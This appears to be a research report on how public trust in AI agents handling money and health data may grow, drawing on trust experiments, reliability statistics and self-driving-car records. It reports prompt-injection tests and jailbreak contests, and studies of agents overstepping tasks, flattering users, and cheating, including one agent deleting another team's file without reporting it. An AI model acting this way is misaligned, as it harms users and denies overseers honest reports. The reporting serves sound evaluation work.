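The company offering an agent may matter as much as what the agent can do. Online banking and patient portals spread through institutions that already held people's data, while most of today's agents come from outside companies. If hospitals built AI agents into their own portals, many of the 65% of adults who use online records could have one within a year or two, without connecting anything or deciding to trust an AI company. A forecaster should therefore say in advance whether using an agent from a person's own hospital or bank counts as trusting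 an AI agent with sensitive data.

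## Experiments on errors, reliability and disclosure

The histories of online shopping and patient portals show how long people took to adopt them but rarely why, because devices, rules and habits changed together. An experiment can isolate a cause, since the researcher decides who sees a machine make a mistake and who gets a reward for sharing data. In these experiments, people often rely on software readily until they see it fail, and may then need to see many successes before they trust it as much again. Many also give up personal data more easily than their stated views suggest. But the best-known studies of trust lasted an hour or less and participants had little at risk, so the studies are better evidence of what changes trust than of how many years that takes.

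### Trust before and after an error

In a 1992 experiment, John Lee and Neville Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurization plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. Their trust in the controllers rose steadily while the plant ran well, fell after a fault, and recovered gradually. In his thesis on the same kind of plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee also found that even a brief fault affected trust over several trials.

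The thesis links people's use of the controllers to their confidence in their own skill as well as their trust in the controllers. People who are confident doing their own accounts may therefore ignore an agent they trust, while people who lack that confidence may use an agent they trust less.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on reactions to software errors, five studies with 2,367 people. Participants predicted either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, they had seen how accurate the model was, how accurate the person was, both, or neither.

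People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better, but the group was still among the least likely to choose it. The same happened when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so pride in one's own judgment cannot be the whole explanation.

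In the first study, the published statistical tests imply a correlation of 0.38 between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model. The implied correlation is only 0.12 to 0.23 in the three other studies that tested this. In one of those three, the effect among people who had seen the model perform better could have been due to chance.

People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on average, on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen the model's results. They rated their confidence in their own predictions at 2.70, compared with 2.47 among those who had seen their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

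People may have lost some of their trust because they had expected too much of the model. In the largest study, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. A company that advertises a nearly flawless agent may therefore lose more trust over the first error than one that warns its customers to expect mistakes.

Giving people some control over a model's predictions makes them much more willing to use it. In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a math test. They told everyone that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it, although on average they changed its predictions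 by less than five.

In another study in the paper, people were about as willing to use the model when they could change its predictions only slightly as when they could change them more. People who could adjust the model also kept their confidence in it after it made errors. An approval step gives an agent's user similar control, which may help explain why polls find far more support for agents that wait for approval. But participants in the first study risked only a bonus of up to $5, and changing a number is easier than catching a fraudulent payment.

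Other experiments found that people prefer software's advice to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, and let them revise their guess. They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The algorithm group moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice on average, compared with 30% for the other group. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Similar differences appeared when participants predicted the popularity of songs and whether two people would be attracted to each other.

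Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a society for the study of decision making, and offered them a chance of a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that participants would follow people's advice more than the algorithm's. If experts got even the direction of an effect wrong in a simple experiment, forecasters of public trust should be wary of expert intuition.

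The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues measured trust before people had seen the algorithm make any errors. Participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model's results were also more confident in it than in people. People's preference for an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues asked whose estimate should decide a bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

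Together, the experiments suggest that a new user may begin with considerable faith in an agent's ability and lose much of it at the first visible mistake. This seems to conflict with the polls, in which most people who have never seen an agent fail still refuse to give it their money. The difference is probably the risk, since people who followed bad advice about a man's weight lost, at worst, their chance in a raffle for $10. Under Mayer and colleagues' model, the same level of trust can be enough for someone to accept a guess about weight but not to hand over access to their bank account.

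People may also prefer software because they don't suspect it of having an agenda. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, found that people distrusted experts whether they stuck to their advice, which suggested bias, or changed it, which suggested ignorance. People followed algorithmic advisers much more readily. A shopping agent could lose this advantage once its users learn that it earns a commission.

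### A formula for losing and regaining trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the pattern of sudden loss and slow recovery into a formula. They describe a person's trust in a machine with a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust). Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape. The model works as follows:

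1. α and β start at values that reflect the person's attitude before using the machine.
2. Each success adds a fixed amount to α.
3. Each failure adds a fixed amount, usually a larger one, to β.
4. Predicted trust is the average of the curve, α / (α + β).

Suppose a woman has just let an agent pay her bills. Her trust in it is α/(α + β), where α starts at 8 and β at 2, so it begins at 0.80. Each correct payment adds 1 to α, and each wrong one adds 5 to β. If the next payment is correct, her trust rises to 9/11, or 0.82, and if it is wrong, her trust falls to 8/15, or 0.53.

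Five correct payments would raise α to 13 and her trust to 13/20, or 0.65, which is still below the 0.8 she had before the failure. Before the failure, α was four times β. The failure raised β to 7, so α must reach 28 to restore that ratio, which takes 20 correct payments in total. In general, the number of successes needed to restore trust is the weight of a failure, counted in successes, multiplied by t / (1 − t), where t is trust before the failure.

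The table applies the same weights to a new user, whose α and β sum to 10, and to an experienced user, whose α and β sum to 100.

| Trust before the failure | New user's trust after it | Experienced user's trust after it | Successes needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 45 |

A new user loses far more trust than an experienced one after the same failure, but both need the same number of successes to recover fully. Some evidence suggests that first experiences matter more than later ones with AI too. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, cites research in which people formed expectations from their early use of an AI system and revised them only cautiously.

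The time needed to regain trust depends on how often people use the agent. If it pays six bills a month, 20 correct payments take more than three months. If it handles an email every day, 20 successes take less than three weeks. An agent that does small, frequent tasks could therefore regain trust after a mistake much sooner than one that files an annual tax return.

The formula also predicts where trust will eventually settle if the agent's reliability stays the same. If r is the share of tasks that succeed, and a failure weighs as much as five successes, trust settles at r / (r + 5(1 − r)). That is 0.64 for an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and 0.95 for one that succeeds on 99%. If successes and failures weighed the same, trust would settle at r. People who weigh failures more heavily may therefore trust an agent less than its record justifies, however long they use it.

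Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. The drones looked for threats in images and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, in a session of about an hour. For most of them, a failure affected trust more than a success did. The example above equates one failure with five successes only as an illustration. In the researchers' own example, one failure equals two and a half successes, so the woman would need ten correct payments to recover instead of 20.

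The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's older model. The newer model had this error when it used each person's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth rating after that. With only every twenty-fifth rating, the error rose to 0.085. Most pollsters have far less data, perhaps one reading a year, often from a different sample of people.

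Some participants did not fit the pattern. Four of the 39 reported almost no trust throughout, however the drones performed, and some others' trust swung widely. If some of the public behave like those four, better agents will not win them over. That would limit adoption, although a sample of 39 is far too small to estimate the limit.

The model assumes that the machine's ability never changes, that every task either succeeds or fails, and that the person learns the result at once. Agents break all three assumptions. Companies update them often, a task can go partly wrong, and a customer may discover a mistaken payment only when she reads her statement, or never learn that an agent has passed on her medical history. The model also gives every failure the same weight, whether the agent books the wrong restaurant or empties an account.

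A robot experiment suggests that how much errors and apologies affect trust depends on the task and the person. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust in a robot after a success, a scripted failure and an apology. Trust fell less when the robot failed a delivery than when it failed to give correct information, and the apology restored more of the lost trust after the failed delivery. Single errors had little effect on optimistic participants, while pessimists cared more about seeing the robot correct its mistake than about the apology. After two errors, people were less willing to give the robot work.

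### Errors that people miss

An error can reduce trust only if someone notices it, and experiments with AI advisers and agents suggest that people often miss errors. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. Those who relied on a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have alone. Their results recovered once the researchers told them how accurate the adviser was.

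Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, but its user notices only half of its failures and counts the rest as successes. To her, it appears to succeed 95% of the time, so under the formula her trust settles at 0.79 instead of 0.64. Public trust could therefore rise because agents' mistakes become harder to spot, even if the agents are no more reliable.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes an experiment in which 248 people used agents built on large language models for six everyday tasks, including making a credit card payment. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out, and participants were involved in each stage to varying degrees. Their involvement did not reliably align their trust with the agent's performance, and plausible but wrong plans misled them. However, involving users while the agent carried out its plan gave the best results on most tasks. An approval step can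 therefore make an agent safer without helping its user judge how far to trust it.

Showing people more of an agent's work has mixed effects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which participants who checked a detailed list of an agent's steps still missed small errors with serious consequences. The steps gave them useful context but could also give them a reason to rely on the agent too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews related research in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced programmers made a similar mistake when they assumed that an agent would follow its plan exactly.

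The same review also cites a study in which users preferred more flattering models and trusted them more. But flattery can make advice less useful. In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino reports on a chatbot that researchers built to challenge mistaken beliefs about money. It had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while an off-the-shelf chatbot did little more than a text box asking them to reflect. Eric So, one of the researchers, attributes the difference partly to ordinary chatbots' tendency to agree with users. A company could therefore gain trust by making its agent more agreeable and less helpful.

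Permission prompts stop some unwanted actions but let many through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who answered prompts while an agent worked approved 96 of the 238 prompts (40%) for actions that overstepped the agent's task.

Other participants in the same experiment wrote their own permission rules in advance. In the first sample of 94 people, they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who relied on prompts alone. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points. Still, the result suggests that a customer's settings may not be a careful statement of what she is willing to allow.

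A short experiment may also make approval steps look more effective than they are, because participants have little time to fall into the unthinking approval that worries Meta's executives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity regard this "approval fatigue" as a central weakness. It also cites Anthropic's data on deployed agents, which suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often.

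This is a rare sign that, as people gain experience with an agent, they move from approving its actions to letting it act without approval. It does not show that experience is the cause, because people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced. Experienced users may also be more comfortable with technology than the average adult.

### Giving up data for convenience or a small reward

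The privacy paradox is the gap between people's concern for privacy and their behavior. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) studied it in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* as thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) signed up for a digital wallet. The researchers first released their findings in 2017.

The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students a small reward, which sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also listed wallets in random order, and the order affected which one students chose, often against their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information made students more willing to give up data, and explaining the privacy trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences.

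This is stronger evidence than answers to a hypothetical question, because the students made real choices about a real product. But the email addresses belonged to their friends, so most of any harm would have fallen on other people. An email address is also much less sensitive than a bank statement, and classmates' addresses may have been easy to find anyway. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a small reward would persuade people to hand over their own medical records.

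The students may have been both rational and sincere. A person can care about privacy and still value it less than a reward or a few saved minutes, just as many early online shoppers disliked giving out their card details but did so anyway. Asking people in a survey whether they care about privacy doesn't measure what they would accept in exchange for it.

A reward can therefore increase the use of AI agents without changing how willing people say they are to use them. A more convenient product or a new default setting can do the same. For example, if an AI company paid customers $20 to connect a bank account, many more might do so while poll results stayed the same.

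### Telling an AI what people hide from an adviser

Some people would rather tell an embarrassing secret to an AI than to a human. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined having a large credit card debt, caused either by unavoidable medical bills or by frivolous spending. Most preferred to explain the problem to a human adviser, unless the cause was embarrassing.

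The second experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent each adviser seemed. Either enough embarrassment or a skilled enough AI could lead people to choose the AI, but participants generally rated human advisers as more competent. This is consistent with algorithm appreciation, because Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with ordinary people, while So and colleagues compared an AI with a professional.

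In the third experiment, participants described an embarrassing financial or technical problem they had had themselves and earned more money for revealing more. They tried to justify their behavior 33% of the time with a human adviser but only 15% of the time with an AI. This suggests they felt less judged by the AI, but it does not by itself show that they revealed more to it, since a person can reveal everything and still make excuses.

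Fear of judgment also differs from fear of misuse. A man might tell ChatGPT about his gambling debts because no human is listening, yet refuse to give it access to the account that shows them. According to So, an AI loses its appeal if people worry that a human will eventually see what they wrote. A leak of private conversations could therefore quickly end people's willingness to confess to a chatbot.

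These results suggest that the people who find a subject hardest to discuss with another person may be the first to share data about it with an AI. Debt, addiction and sexual health are likely examples. A poll about "health information" in general would not detect this, because it groups sprained ankles with sexually transmitted infections.

### From an hour in a laboratory to years of public opinion

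These experiments are much better evidence of cause and effect than the yearly polls because they assigned people to groups at random. When people assigned to see a model's mistakes trusted it less than people who did not see them, the mistakes were very likely the reason.

The size of an effect is much harder to carry over from a laboratory to the public. The 44-point increase when people could adjust a model's predictions comes from a university laboratory, where the average participant was 22 and the task took about 20 minutes. An older person deciding about her retirement savings has more to lose, and she can take months, ask her daughter, or wait to see what happens to other people.

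Experiments also give everyone the same amount of experience, while in ordinary life the people who distrust agents most are likely to avoid them. Those people don't see the successes that might change their minds, though they may still hear about the failures. Suppose that 30% of adults use an agent and have an average trust of 0.80, while the other 70% have an average trust of 0.30. If a year of good service raises users' trust to 0.90 and nobody else's changes, the public average rises only from 0.45 to 0.48. This could be one reason Americans' use of AI has grown much faster than their trust in it.

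Guo and Yang's experiment may miss effects that take longer than an hour to appear. Participants saw 100 results in about an hour, but a woman whose agent pays six bills a month would need almost a year and a half to see as many. In that time she might forget an old mistake, or a news story might remind her of it. The formula has no term for forgetting, so it counts a failure from last year the same as one from this morning.

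Following the same people for a year or more would avoid most of these problems, but a survey could provide a cheaper first test. The questionnaire in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes five types of agent failure. For each type, respondents who have experienced the failure report how likely they were to delegate similar tasks again, and the rest report how likely they would be. If people who have experienced a failure are more willing to delegate again than those who only imagine one, polls of non-users will understate how many would keep using an agent after a failure.

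## How long a safety record must be, and what self-driving cars show

If an agent has handled a woman's errands and bills for a year without a mistake, she has good reason to think it competent but much less reason to think it safe, because she probably wouldn't have seen an error that happens once in a thousand tasks. Companies can learn more by combining many users' records, but only under conditions that AI agents often don't meet. Even a long and well-measured record may do little to change public opinion. Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers, yet American drivers were more afraid of self-driving cars in 2025 than in 2022, when Waymo had yet to drive most of its miles.

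### The rule of three

An agent's failure rate, p, is the share of tasks in which it causes a specified harm, such as paying the wrong person. Each task goes well with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another, then n tasks in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

A clean record can never show that p is zero. It can show that p is probably not high, because a high rate would almost certainly have produced a failure by now. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

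1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

Someone who delegates ten tasks a week delegates 520 a year. By the statistical rule of three, we can be 95% confident after a year without errors only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 170. An agent that sent money to the wrong person once in every 300 tasks would have an 18% chance of getting through that year without an error.

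| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Time for one user | Time for 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 weeks | 5 hours |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5.8 years | 2 days |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 58 years | 3 weeks |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 577 years | 30 weeks |

Even the failure rate in the last row may be too high for a popular product. If ten million people each delegated 520 tasks a year, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 52,000 harmful errors a year.

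### What a pooled record assumes

A thousand users can accumulate as much experience with an agent in 30 weeks as one user would in 577 years. But their combined record is good evidence only if they notice and report every harm, their tasks resemble those of the next user, and the agent stays the same. Model updates and deliberate attacks make all three conditions less likely to hold.

If users report only one harm in ten, 300,000 tasks without a report rule out only failure rates above 1 in 10,000, a bound ten times weaker than if users reported every harm. Leaks of private data are especially likely to go unreported, partly because a thief who steals data through an agent has good reason to hide the theft. An update can also make harms harder to notice if the new version's mistakes are more plausible.

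The recorded tasks must also be comparable to the new ones, so a million grocery orders are poor evidence about mortgage payments. After an update, users may hand over harder tasks that the old record does not cover. Attackers look for situations that nobody has tested. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that Anthropic commissioned. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each to see whether instructions hidden in what the agent read could hijack it, and none of the attacks worked. By the rule of three, 720 clean runs would put the failure rate below 1 in 240. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then tried an attack designed for that agent and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. Both results can be right, because the rule applies only to tasks like those in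 the record.

Model updates are the biggest problem for the last condition. If a company replaced its model every month, one user would complete about 43 tasks with each version, and a month without failures would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 14. The old record would still be some evidence, since successive versions may behave alike, but nobody could say in advance how much. Attackers can also change an agent's failure rate without any update, by finding a method that works. They can then use it on thousands of accounts in a day, so failures happen together and the tasks are no longer independent.

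### How researchers measured agents in 2026

Researchers cannot wait for agents to harm real customers, so they test agents repeatedly on artificial tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund.

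One of their measures is how consistently an agent gets the same outcome on a task. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeed, double it, subtract one and square the result. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Giving constant failure a perfect score for consistency makes some practical sense, because a user whose agent can never handle refunds learns to do them herself, whereas one whose agent fails at random on one task in five has to check everything.

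Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, even though the models became much more accurate. Many could still fail when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models were better at stating how confident they were and broke the customer-service rules less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

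Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable to someone who doesn't. By that standard, an agent could be ready to act with a person's approval years before it is ready to act alone.

Their study is too small to measure rare disasters. The customer-service test had 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. Even if a model had made no severe errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its severe-error rate at 2.3%, and the true limit would be higher because five attempts at one task are not independent. The researchers also used another AI model to judge violations and left out deliberate attacks.

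Government AI safety institutes have jointly tested whether agents leak sensitive information in nine languages, mainly to learn how such tests should be run. Companies and contests test prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into what a model reads. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct attacks but 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in outside content such as a web page or an email. If those scores are shares of attacks resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. An agent that reads its user's email is exposed mostly to indirect attacks.

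Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security startup, includes results from a contest held in November 2026. Participants made 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave, and 2.8% succeeded. In a similar contest the year before, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). The contests used different models and probably different attacks, so the small difference is not evidence of a trend. In 2026, 0.3% of attempts on the hardest model to break succeeded. But an attacker can try many times, and if attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 26% chance of at least one success.

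The tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

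Rates of cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. But a model's maker is an imperfect guide to how often it cheats, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released the same month, in 18.6%. Customers might not notice if an app switched from one to the other.

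### What the tests omit about ordinary use

Gray Swan's rates may not hold for the woman who delegates 520 tasks a year, because researchers choose scenarios in which cheating is possible and worth measuring. If they did hold, her agent would cheat about four times a year at 0.8% and about 327 times at 62.8%. But an agent would gain little by cheating on most errands, so her true rate could be much lower. It could also be higher in some situations, because tests rarely include a vague request, three years of disorganized email or a user who has stopped checking.

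Testers can miss cheating as well. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated tool to find cheating in old test records and had people confirm each case. It warns that the tool may have missed some, so models may have cheated more often than its counts show.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about agents. Of these, 121 (3.4%) described severe harm and 1,468 (40.7%) described no real damage. Because these are percentages of complaints, and people seldom post about tasks an agent completed correctly, the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often.

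Counting near misses is one way around the shortage of data. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers of agents that handle money record every prohibited action an agent attempts, including those that safeguards block. Attempts should be more common than completed harms, so a few thousand runs could reveal a tendency toward prohibited actions that would take far longer to show up as losses. The paper also proposes that testers set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and report each measure separately, so that a good average cannot hide a bad result.

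### Waymo's record

Self-driving cars have the kind of safety record that AI agents lack, because miles are easy to count, most crashes are hard to hide, and human drivers provide a standard for comparison.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the same mathematics as the rule of three to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

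Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver as of its September 2026 report (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but their figure applies only to a record with no deaths. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

Less serious crashes are common enough to measure much sooner. Waymo calculated that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved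 In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the general result. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That implies about 64 Waymo crashes, so chance alone could move the rate to anywhere between about 1.0 and 1.6, still far below the human rate. Errors in classifying crashes are a bigger worry than chance because, as Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, data on automated cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

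Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies widely between cities. Its crash rate was 76% lower than theirs in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. A car's safety record in one city is therefore uncertain evidence about its safety in another, and an agent's record on one task is probably weaker evidence about another task, because an agent's tasks vary far more than city streets do.

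### A decade of fear

AAA, the American motoring organization, has surveyed drivers about self-driving cars since 2016. If safety records changed people's opinions, fear of the cars should have fallen as the evidence grew.

| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| 2016 | About 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
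| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

Fear was lower in 2025 than in 2016, but it moved up and down by ten points or more in between. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reports that it rose from 63% to 73% within a few months, soon after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian for the first time. *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports another rise, from 55% to 68% in a year, before Waymo had built up most of its safety record.

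Fear of self-driving cars fell by five percentage points between 2024 and 2025, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The 2025 survey had just over 1,000 respondents, and if the 2024 sample was similar, the fall is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about four points. The share who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13%, and another 26% were unsure, according to KQAK's *AAA*. Some people may therefore be moving from fear to uncertainty before they reach trust, and a survey that offers only "afraid" or "not afraid" as answers would count them as trusting too early.

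*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026), from AAA's research foundation, measured comfort instead of fear and found a less encouraging trend. Between 2019 and 2025, drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways but less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars. Drivers also shifted toward preferring partial automation, in which the car steers and brakes while a person supervises. Polls on AI agents show a similar preference for keeping a person in charge.

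Surveys from 2026 suggest that people's opinion of a company and their interest in using its product can move in opposite directions. More Americans have become open to robotaxis, though many still have concerns (Broderick, 2026). YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during the year while more of them considered using it. Similarly, people who distrust Meta may still use its agent.

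### The Cruise accident

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over after a collision is usually the safe thing to do, but it made her injuries worse in this situation, which the car's designers had not foreseen.

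Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to the department, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024, the company admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the accident, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business. Concealment probably harmed Cruise more than the car's mistake alone would have, because regulators could no longer rely on the company's account of its own safety.

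The accident did not produce a visible jump in national fear. AAA's figure was 68% in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024, a few months after the accident. Fear might have fallen further without it, but there was no rise like the ten-point one in 2018. One accident can therefore remove a service from the market even if public opinion barely changes. Similarly, a regulator or a bank could block an AI agent from people's bank accounts while polls of its potential users stayed flat.

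### Cities and riders

Having safe robotaxis on the roads does not seem to have reassured most residents of Los Angeles County. University of Southern California researchers surveyed 1,280 residents between February and May 2026. Most doubted that autonomous ride-hailing services were safe, and only 5% had recently used one, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Yet this was one of the places where IIHS found the largest safety advantage.

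Britons have had much less chance to see robotaxis than Angelenos, and they are even warier of them. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of any country surveyed. But Britons and Angelenos also differ in how they travel and what their news covers, and the two surveys asked different questions. Companies also choose where to launch, and may prefer cities whose residents and politicians already like the idea. A fair comparison would repeatedly ask people in similar cities the same question, starting before the first launch.

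People can also expect self-driving cars to become safe without wanting to ride in them. Most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to think they will one day be as safe as human drivers, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* Better crash statistics would probably do little to reassure people who already expect them, but stronger rules might do more. Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, according to a poll described by Ardary (2026) in *Poll*.

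Robotaxi riders may trust the cars more than non-riders do, but self-selection would explain part of any difference, because the people most afraid of the cars never get in. The same problem affects an early AAA survey, which found that owners of partly automated cars were 75% more likely than other drivers to trust the technology, according to Automotive Fleet. If 20% of other drivers trusted it, for example, 35% of owners did. AAA took the result as a sign that experience eases fear, but it could equally mean that people who already trusted such features were the ones who bought them.

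Even if every robotaxi rider in the Los Angeles survey had learned to trust the cars by using them, that would have directly raised trust in the county by at most five percentage points.

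## Breaches, losses and who pays for them

Waymo's good safety record did little to raise trust in self-driving cars, and a serious failure might lower it by more. After large data breaches, people have often said they trusted the company less, but most kept using it, especially when leaving was hard or someone else covered the loss. US law makes banks cover most losses from stolen cards, but it may protect customers far less when their own AI agent pays the wrong person. Refunds also can't undo the leak of private information such as a diagnosis.

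### What customers did after three breaches

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had not consented. Surveys that spring found that confidence in Facebook's protection of privacy had fallen sharply, and some users said they had deleted the app or taken a break from it. Yet Facebook's quarterly results showed almost no change in daily users in the United States and Canada that year. Daily use dipped in Europe, but new EU privacy rules took effect at about the same time and may have been the cause. Counts of daily users also don't show whether people who stayed shared less.

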